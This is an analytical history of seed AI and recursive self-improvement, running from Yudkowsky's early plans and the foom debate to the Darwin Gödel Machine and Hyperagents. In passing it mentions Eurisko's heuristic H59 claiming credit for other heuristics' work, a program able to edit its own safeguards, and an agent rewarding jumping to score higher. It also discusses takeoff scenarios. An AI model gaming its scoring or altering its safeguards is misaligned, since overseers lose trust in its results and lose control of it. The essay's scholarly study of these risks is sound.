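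He was similarly doubtful about the Planetary AI Pool, through which AIs everywhere would exchange the heuristics they had found. It would apply a huge amount of computing power to small improvements, but no single intelligence would direct the work. He wondered whether the pool would collect all the easy gains in its first two days and then find nothing interesting. His worry was very close to Hanson's objection, except that it was about the pool and not the seed AI itself.

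The remaining step was Elisson. Its programmers would explain every part of it in terms it could understand, from the code to the reasoning behind the design, and give it the goal of thinking better. Yudkowsky believed that an AI that fully understood itself would need little more to invent improvements. He argued that if a huge search through all possible designs could find them in theory, a self-modifying mind that understood how searches work should be able to find them in practice. This is one of the weakest arguments in the plan. Perry's solver could also have found a better version of itself in theory, and understanding why a search takes too long does not always reveal a shorter one.

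In case nanotechnology arrived before the AI was ready, he considered building a seed AI that used brute force to make up for its lack of intelligence. He believed that when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, which made it about a billionth as smart as he was. An AI running on nanotechnological computers might likewise search widely enough to improve itself to human intelligence. He left open whether this would work, but he thought it was worth trying because evolution had produced human intelligence without having any intelligence itself.

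### From open source to a small team

Yudkowsky soon revised the plan. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note saying that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that a private team would instead build the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, and referred readers to the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI".

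He had announced that version in May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." Finney doubted it, particularly the codic cortex, the module meant to let an AI perceive code as people perceive objects. He asked whether it was anything more than an optimizing compiler. He argued that programs could already make small local improvements to code, but that larger ones required a deep understanding of what the code was for, and he did not see how one unintelligent part of a mind could have it.

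Dan Fabulich, another member of the list, replied that a fragment could do part of the work, but the rest of the mind would have to give it something to do. Finney then asked more simply what exactly the module would do, how powerful it would be, and how intelligent. He complained that the document was not very clear about this.

Billy Brown thought the earlier answers were not very informative and offered his own. He argued that an AI without a codic cortex would have to program as people do, using conscious thought for every step and seeing the machine's behaviour only through several layers of translation. That is a good reason to want such a module, but it doesn't answer Finney's question about purpose, because an AI could see code in great detail and still not know why anyone had written it. Fabulich's answer goes further on this point by placing the understanding in the mind as a whole,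 but then the difficult part of seed AI is building that mind.

Yudkowsky came to much the same conclusion. He put general intelligence first in the title of his May 2001 text, "General Intelligence and Seed AI", and that August *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the steps toward such an AI. First its parts would work separately, then all together to produce a single thought that the programmers had planned in advance. After that, the AI would have to deliberate in sequences of thoughts, put together new thoughts freely and form its own concepts, which he expected to happen in roughly that order. To get it to form concepts, the programmers might give it the concept of three billiard balls by hand, then delete the concept and place the AI in a simple world where forming it again would be obvious and useful. The AI would later form the concept of "three", and after that "number".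 He guessed that it could learn to play tic-tac-toe somewhere along the way.

All this time, heuristics would be improving other heuristics in the background "a la Eurisko". Two years earlier, *The Plan to Singularity* had described Eurisko as the best existing seed AI. In 2001 its method had a much smaller role as one process among many, and would run without intelligence until the AI had some to contribute.

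He divided the work into three stages, probably the same three mentioned in the note on the earlier plan. In the first, the program would work toward general intelligence and modify itself only unintelligently. In the second, it would use its general intelligence to understand and change its own design, and rewrite itself in machine code. In the third, people would teach it more than they programmed it, until its skills reached human level or it acquired more hardware.

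The message also defines "hard takeoff" as the point at which an AI begins to improve itself without much further human help and does not stop until it is well beyond human intelligence. An AI that only changes its own code does not meet this definition. Eurisko and Perry's solver, for example, modified themselves but never came near a takeoff.

Yudkowsky thought a takeoff was most likely after an AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but before it equaled a human. For safety, he wanted the programmers to assume that it might come as early as the first stage. He knew how to build several things that he thought would be enough for a takeoff, but he did not know which were necessary, so he could not promise that a takeoff wouldn't happen before all of them were built. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which appeared two months before the message, also has a separate section on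 conservative assumptions for making an AI friendly. Safety work has to come early because a program that can edit all of its code can also edit its safeguards. Lenat's trouble with H59, the heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries, is a small example of why.

### Intelligence first, then self-improvement

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the draft chapter of April 2002, puts general intelligence before recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky called "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". Most of the chapter is about how to build a general intelligence, and only the last part is about seed AI. Yudkowsky defined a seed AI there as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In 1999 he had defined it by what it does. Under the new definition, a program could be a seed AI for years before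 it improved itself at all.

The chapter is also more careful about Eurisko. Yudkowsky cited Lenat's article and, citing Ritchie and Hanna's criticism, added that the results were controversial and might have been "mildly exaggerated". But he thought the design had been worth copying, and was surprised that almost nobody had done so, apparently not even Cyc. He guessed that other researchers had left it alone because Lenat had not released the code and nobody could rebuild such a system in an afternoon. He thought they had treated Eurisko as a failed hypothesis rather than a useful tool.

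Yudkowsky also described how self-improvement would begin. Suppose an AI rewrites the component that searches its memory. The AI is now partly responsible for how that component works. If the programmers later make the AI more intelligent, it may be able to improve the component again without their help, which adds to the effect of their work. He called this self-encapsulation. The added effect is small while the AI has rewritten only a few components, and a second round of improvements does not guarantee a third.

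He then distinguished several levels of self-improvement. At the lowest, an AI has a few fixed routines and stops when it has used them up. Above that, it searches for improvements, but each one of similar size takes many times as much computing power as the last. Perry's solver seems to belong at this level. An AI at the next level has usually found more possible improvements than it can make before its programmers improve it again, but only the programmers can make it intelligent enough to find new kinds. At the highest level he described in detail, the AI's own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to do so.

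Eurisko is hard to place on this scale. Its new slots occasionally made further discoveries possible, which is a feature of the highest level. But it depended on Lenat whenever it moved to a new subject, and it sometimes ran out of things to try.

Open-ended self-improvement would come after these levels, and an AI that reached it could continue without programmers. Yudkowsky returned to the ladder he had described to Hanson in 1998 and asked whether the improvements an AI can find on one rung are enough to take it to the next. He also compared the improvements to dominoes, where the first may knock over two others or the entire row, depending less on its size than on how the rest are arranged. He admitted that he had no idea where open-ended improvement would begin, though in 1998 he had guessed that it would begin at architecture. He also had no idea how fast an AI would progress after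 reaching that point.

He was more confident that progress would not stop at the human level. He argued that humans are just the first species intelligent enough to study their own evolution, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if a basic limit on intelligence lay exactly at their level. This is a good argument against a law of nature that stops minds there, but it is less convincing against a slowdown, because people would build the AI and teach it what they know about designing minds. Once the AI had used up that human knowledge, it would have to start making its own discoveries, and it would therefore reach that point somewhere near the human level.

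Yudkowsky also thought it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to claim that people could build an AI equal to themselves, but that the AI could never learn to improve its own code. People no smarter than the AI would already have written that code. He thought an AI with a sense for code, which people lack, might even program better than people before it equalled them in general intelligence. As with Good's machine, though, the AI might have to match a whole team of programmers. Improving a mind that already equals its makers may also be harder than building it to that level.

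The chapter cites a 1993 work by Vinge, who quoted Good's argument in an essay that year. So Yudkowsky had very probably seen the argument by April 2002, if only in Vinge's quotation. The citation is too late to show that the argument was a source for the seed AI of 1998.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Hall's 2007 article on self-improving AI begins by observing that attempts to build an AI that learns and improves itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century. The belief that someone could build one had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy". Technological optimists, he noted, still believed that such a system is possible and would produce rapid, exponential growth in intelligence. The question is whether there is a level of intelligence from which a system can keep improving without limit.

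The record is good evidence against the hope that a simple program will become intelligent just because it can change itself. Samuel, Lenat and Perry worked on very different problems, and each of their programs got better quickly at first and then stopped improving. Each had a limited stock of features, concepts or tricks, and could not add enough good new ones by itself.

These stalled programs are weaker evidence against a threshold. If self-improvement has one, like von Neumann's complexity barrier, and all these programs were below it, they would have stalled whether or not unlimited improvement is possible above it. But this defence works equally well after every failure. It becomes persuasive only if someone can say in advance roughly where the threshold is, and in 2002 Yudkowsky could not.

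Perry had meanwhile found a different reason for doubt, which he thought he had missed while writing his thesis. In his example, a solver called Pete spends 24 hours improving itself and becomes Joe. If Joe and an unimproved Pete are then given a problem that takes Joe 30 days, Pete can spend the first day turning itself into Joe and finish in 31 days, so Joe has almost no advantage on a hard problem. Perry concluded that self-improvement could be useful but was not "the Big Fix", and that Minsky's spiral of acceleration had a built-in limit.

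The arithmetic is right, but it compares Joe with Pete, a program that can become Joe. Pete does well only because self-improvement works. Both would be extraordinarily fast compared with a solver that could not improve itself and needed a century for the same problem. The argument does show that a program's ability to improve itself is part of its ability, so people should not judge such a program only by its first-day performance, and this gives them little reason to worry less about the spiral.

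The best reason to think that unlimited improvement is possible is the history of human science. For centuries, scientists have kept finding new concepts and methods without outside help, and some of those methods have made further discoveries easier. This is only weak self-improvement by Yudkowsky's definitions, but that makes the example stronger here, because it suggests that even a constant intelligence can keep making progress for a very long time if it is high enough.

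The example of science offers less support for the idea that a seed AI could start with little intelligence. Science needed large numbers of people who already had human intelligence, and no community of less intelligent animals has done anything similar. A machine that equalled those people might keep making progress as they have, and could also improve its own mind. That would make it more like the machine in Good's argument than like a program that starts out far less intelligent than its programmers.

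## Who has been credited with the idea, 2007 to 2026

In September 2007 Yudkowsky listed two advocates of the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good and himself. The list appears in "Three Major Singularity Schools" (MIRI 2007), a short post on the blog of the Singularity Institute, which was later renamed MIRI. Yudkowsky complained that people were using "Singularity" for three different ideas. The first, held by the inventor Ray Kurzweil among others, is that technology will accelerate along smooth, predictable curves. The second, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, is that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do. The third, the intelligence explosion, is that smarter minds will be better at making minds smarter still. In its strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

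Good never stated that condition, so the post credits him with a more exact theory than he had. The condition is much closer to Yudkowsky's own Transcend Point of 1998. But the post only names advocates of the idea and does not say who thought of it first. Around 2006 Yudkowsky had also cited Good's 1965 paper in support of recursive self-improvement.

The division into three schools is less fair to Vinge, who repeated Good's argument in 1993 and expected each generation of minds to arrive faster than the last. Yudkowsky's own 1996 page does not fit into one school either, since it drew on all three.

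### Flatline or explosion

Ten years after their first exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI again in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, most of them from late 2008. They used "foom" to describe an AI becoming far more capable than anything else around. Yudkowsky expected this to take hours or weeks, not years.

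Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

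Engelbart's plan is another precedent for improvement that speeds up further improvement, though in his plan people did the improving. Yudkowsky replied that this made the feedback too weak, because a better mouse may help an engineer a little but doesn't change the engineer's brain.

He worked this out in a post called "Recursive Self-Improvement". Natural selection built the human brain, brains invented methods such as science, those methods produced knowledge, and people used the knowledge to build things like bridges, but no bridge changed the design of the brain. Now suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory uses the old one. The AI can solve the problem like any other and then install the solution in itself, so that the last step in the chain changes the first. This is a much clearer statement of what he had meant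 in 1998 by "C" being optimized by "C".

He illustrated the effect with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. An owner who buys more bonds with it gets compound interest. In the first case the total grows at a constant rate, and in the second the rate depends on the total:

dy/dt = m · y

As in 1998, he did not think such an equation described a real AI. He used it to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue.

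Yudkowsky argued that feedback alone was not enough to sustain self-improvement, and his examples of failure were an optimizing compiler and Eurisko. Even a compiler that used its extra speed to look for more optimizations would level off. An initial gain of 20 per cent would grow to 24, then 24.8, and never exceed 25. Eurisko did better because it modified some of the heuristics that modify heuristics, and these made a few more modifications before the process "runs out of steam and flatlines". He still thought Eurisko might be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but said it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

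He concluded from this that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up". He compared steady progress at a pace people could follow to flying through a keyhole, because it would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

This repeats his 1998 claim that growth is either flat or sharp, but there are more possibilities between the two than he suggested. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the level already reached, an AI that starts at level 1 might be at 36 after ten units of time, 121 after twenty and 2,601 after a hundred. Its progress never stops or explodes. Many other laws of diminishing returns give a similar curve. His argument about speed is stronger, since even this curve would look like an explosion to people if the unit of time were an hour.

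Yudkowsky also had evidence that he had not used against Hanson in 1998. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and a human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Better brains therefore did not become drastically harder for evolution to find, at least up to the human level. This is a fair reply to the claim that improvements always run out quickly, but it is little guide to what happens above the human level. Yudkowsky admitted that intelligent redesign might face diminishing returns even though blind evolution had not.

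He cited Good only for the outcome. In his account the AI starts as "a baby" that would stop improving almost at once if left to itself. Its programmers keep improving it until its own improvements are large enough to lead to others, and then "you get what I. J. Good called an 'intelligence explosion'". Good's paper does not describe the early stage in which the AI depends on its programmers.

### What Lenat's career shows

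On the day Yudkowsky posted this, Hanson defended Lenat's later project, Cyc, in a post titled "I Heart Cyc". Yudkowsky had written that Lenat built Eurisko "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson thought that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously what Lenat had learned from it. In Hanson's summary, Lenat had learned that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so people would have to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to ask questions and read for itself. If Lenat was right, an AI that redesigned its own architecture would gain much less than Yudkowsky expected.

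Hanson quoted a 1993 article in which Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called content the bottleneck. They wrote that researchers could get only so far by working on architecture, implementation and representation. Eurisko gives this some support, because Lenat had to add 146 concepts by hand before it could play Traveller. But Eurisko is also evidence against the claim, because the change that helped it most, dividing its heuristics into small slots, improved its representation and added no knowledge about any subject.

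Yudkowsky replied that Cyc's knowledge was almost all fake. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, he argued, but Cyc would be left with little more than simple mathematics. Hanson answered that a person whose every word became a random symbol could no longer hold a conversation, so the test was a terrible way to measure the knowledge behind conversation. Hanson has a point, although that person could still recognize a dog, which Cyc could not do.

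Today's language models support part of each side's view. They needed an enormous amount of content, as Lenat expected, but they learned it from text by a general method, without people entering it fact by fact.

Hanson also had a more general reason, which did not depend on Cyc, to doubt that the design of minds would improve suddenly. In a 2010 post, he compared a mind to New York, which works well because people got a great many details right. He did not expect anyone to discover a theory of cities that would suddenly make one city vastly better than the rest.

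### Good's thesis, restated

By 2013 Yudkowsky was attributing the whole subject to Good. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* begins by quoting Good, but its paraphrase of him has a machine building "a smarter version of itself". That is closer to seed AI than Good's own phrase, "even better machines".

The paper's central question is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much intelligence an AI gains each time it uses its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The AI can then reinvest what it gains. Yudkowsky introduced the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies down if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and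 its output doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000 times in the 28 minutes before the team shut it down.

The growth was slow enough to control because a few of the neutrons come out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. Two reactions can therefore have the same return per round but run at very different speeds. Yudkowsky's 1998 model counted rounds of improvement but left out how long each round takes, which the comparison takes into account.

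He described three cases:

- If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose the return on an amount of work is only its logarithm. Work of 1,000 units then returns about 6.91, and reinvesting that raises the return by less than 0.01.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, AIs gradually speed up the growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would double every month to every year.
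- If *k* is well above 1 and each round is short, one AI improves its software, acquires more hardware and goes on to develop nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky still argued for the last case, but more carefully than in his 2008 posts. He had wanted to rule out the middle case then, but in the paper he treats it as a serious position that evidence might support. He also presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

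### The term or the theory

In an online discussion, one commenter objected that Wikipedia described Yudkowsky as the originator of "Seed AI theory" when he had only coined the term, and quoted Good's 1965 paragraph as proof that the idea was older. Another replied that the "theory" was probably one of Yudkowsky's long texts on the subject, which was his own, and that the Wikipedia article was best read as marketing for the Singularity Institute. They disagreed mainly about whether "theory" meant the general idea or Yudkowsky's particular account of it.

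The objection also relied on Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Ventus* (2000). In one passage, people build a machine "which knew how to build a machine smarter than itself". That machine builds another, and this continues until the machines are smarter than humans and people call them gods. In another passage, researchers send "Wind seeds" to a distant world at a fraction of the speed of light, and the seeds grow into something nobody expected.

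Schroeder's novel came out too late to be evidence of where the idea originated, because Yudkowsky's announcement of September 1998 already lists a chapter called "Seed AIs". Schroeder may have thought of the story earlier, but nothing suggests that Yudkowsky knew of it. The novel's resemblance to seed AI is also limited. The first passage retells Good's line of successors as history. The Winds are closer to seed AI, since they start small and develop by themselves, but the quoted passages do not describe a program that understands its code and rewrites it. One reader of these passages saw Good's influence and not much of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky, whose text was online from 1998, may have influenced Schroeder, but the word "seed" does not prove it, because it is a natural choice for something that grows.

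The LessWrong wiki's entry *Seed AI* calls seed AI "a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky" but begins the history of the idea with Arthur Samuel in 1959. Samuel is an odd starting point, since his checkers program could not modify its own code. Minsky's 1966 article would have been a better choice.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers who build self-improving programs usually trace them to Schmidhuber. In 2003 he described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has found a proof that the rewrite will make it more successful. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls it the first concept of a fully self-referential program of this kind. That is too strong if it means the first idea of a program that rewrites itself, because Minsky and Yudkowsky had described such programs earlier and Lenat had partly built one. But none of them had given an exact rule for deciding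 which changes to accept.

The rule also makes the machine impractical. A tool for running tests, for example, may help an AI write better code, but whether it does depends on the task and how the AI was trained, and nobody knows how to prove that it will. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with experiment. Their program changes itself, takes a test and records the result.

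The system starts as a simple coding agent, a program that passes a task to a language model and lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few working descendants. The chosen agent reviews its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new version then takes a programming test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

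After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests changes to existing Python software, up from 20.0 per cent at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements were ones a good engineer might make, such as letting the agent view and replace a few lines instead of a whole file, or make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

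The most important result for recursive self-improvement is that gains soon tapered off in another version of the experiment, where the original agent made all the changes and better agents never took over the work of improvement. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at improving agents. Lenat never reported this kind of comparison for Eurisko's fleets.

The loop is much like the one in Perry's program of solvers that improved one another. Two differences probably explain why it got further. The archive lets the system return to an older agent when a line stops improving, which helps with Finney's problem of the local optimum. On SWE-bench, scores fell twice along the line that led to the best agent. The language model also brings a lot of knowledge about what code is for, which Perry's and Lenat's programs lacked.

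The agent can rewrite its own code, but it cannot inspect or redesign the model it runs on. The rewritten code clearly made better use of the model. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best agent, it scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the same model in the original agent.

### Hyperagents

The 2025 system also had a fixed procedure for deciding what an agent should change next. The system could get better at improving itself because it was tested on programming tasks, and modifying itself was also a programming task. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at rewriting its code.

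Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this restriction by putting two agents into one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. Because the meta agent can rewrite itself, the design avoids an endless series of agents, each needing another to improve it. Lenat had avoided the same regress by letting Eurisko's heuristics work on one another.

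| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Code for doing the task | can change | can change |
| Procedure for deciding what to change | fixed | can change |
| Choice of which agent to develop next | fixed | fixed in the main experiments |
| Tests and scoring | fixed | fixed |
| Language model | fixed | fixed |

On the full Polyglot test the new system improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about as large a gain as the old one had made. Outside programming, the new system did better than the old one. One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. Another was to write the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot, first to walk and then, in the final test, to raise its body as high as possible. The old system's median score was 0 on both tasks. The new one reached 0.710 on papers and 0.372 on the robot, usually by rewarding jumping,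 which scored higher than standing tall.

Part of the gain came from learning the answer format, since the first agent scored 0 on papers only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. When people adapted the old system to the new tasks by hand, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, which is not significantly worse than the new system over five runs. The new system automated work that people otherwise had to do, but it did not clearly do that work better.

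Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the ability to improve carries over to another subject. They took meta agents that had developed on papers and robots, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The developed meta agents made substantial progress, while the original one typically made none. The developed ones had acquired general methods, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking which changes had worked. Eurisko's rule about nearly extreme values had carried over from one year's Traveller rules to the next, but here the new subject was much further from the old ones, and the experiment included a comparison with the original meta agent.

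The experiments show a program improving its own method of improvement, but not that each gain makes the next one larger. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement.

Both systems prevent the program from changing how it is scored, much as Lenat had to protect some of Eurisko's code after the trouble with H59. The 2025 paper also suggests exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

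### Chosen ancestors

Neither paper mentions Lenat in its account of earlier self-improving AI. The 2025 paper cites Good and Schmidhuber for the early theory, and mentions Yudkowsky only in its discussion of safety, in a list of people who had warned about such systems. The 2026 paper cites Good on how progress speeds up further progress, and cites the Gödel machine and work by Marcus Hutter, both from 2003, for the theory of self-modifying programs. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also relates a series of recent programs to the Gödel machine. One of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, takes into account how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

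Schmidhuber is a documented source for the Darwin Gödel Machine in the fullest sense, because its designers adopted his scheme and replaced one part of it. Good's role is less definite, because he gave them a reason to expect acceleration but no design. Leaving out Eurisko is harder to justify, since it edited its own code and rules for making rules four decades earlier. These lists are also sometimes unreliable. The 2025 paper includes a 2007 work by Hall, apparently the article on the bootstrap fallacy, among practical systems based on neural networks, although that article is a general analysis.

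The press has followed the researchers in assigning credit. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, Schlak (2026) presents Schmidhuber as a pioneer who has worked on recursive self-improvement for more than three decades. The article says that AI researchers were using "foom" as early as 2008 but does not name Yudkowsky, who had used the word in his September 2007 post.

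### Successors and self-rewriting today

Schlak describes recursive self-improvement as an AI programming a more powerful copy of itself, which builds a still more powerful copy, and so on. This is closer to Good's line of machines than to a program that edits itself, and it fits how companies now use AI. A model helps write the code for training its successor, and people run the training, which produces a new model with its own connection weights and leaves the old one unchanged.

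In Good's argument, the machine surpasses every human before it designs anything, whereas current models contribute while people still direct the work. In July 2026 Schlak reported that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI was already improving small pieces of software, such as code that affects how fast a model trains. Anthropic said that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its code, but its developers had to check it line by line. This resembles the long period of shared work that Yudkowsky described in 2002.

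Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that people still choose which part of the code to improve. Yang thought the larger gap was that an AI could not reliably judge its own results. Minsky had made this ability a condition in 1966. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the problem by working only on tasks for which someone has already written a test.

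Jeff Clune, who worked on both of Zhang's systems, was more optimistic. He put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five, and compared the field to AI image generation ten years earlier, just before it began to improve rapidly. Image generation shows that rapid progress is possible, but self-improvement may not be a similar problem. Clune had also co-founded a company that had raised more than $650 million to build such an AI. Schmidhuber expected the real leap to come from robots that can build more robots, an idea closer to von Neumann's self-reproducing machines than to seed AI.

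A model can help train its successor without understanding how either of them works. It can make the training code faster or suggest a better source of data, and the new model may be more capable for reasons nobody can find in its weights. Good expected something like this when he suggested that people might copy the brain's structure without understanding it. Yudkowsky's seed AI, by contrast, was supposed to improve because it understood what each part of its design was for.

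The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents read and rewrite their own code, but most of their ability comes from a model they cannot change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues proposed that a later version might rewrite the script that trains its model, but left this for future work because training takes so much computing power. Such a program would edit itself and also produce a successor, since training would give it a new set of weights, so it would fit both Good's description and Yudkowsky's.
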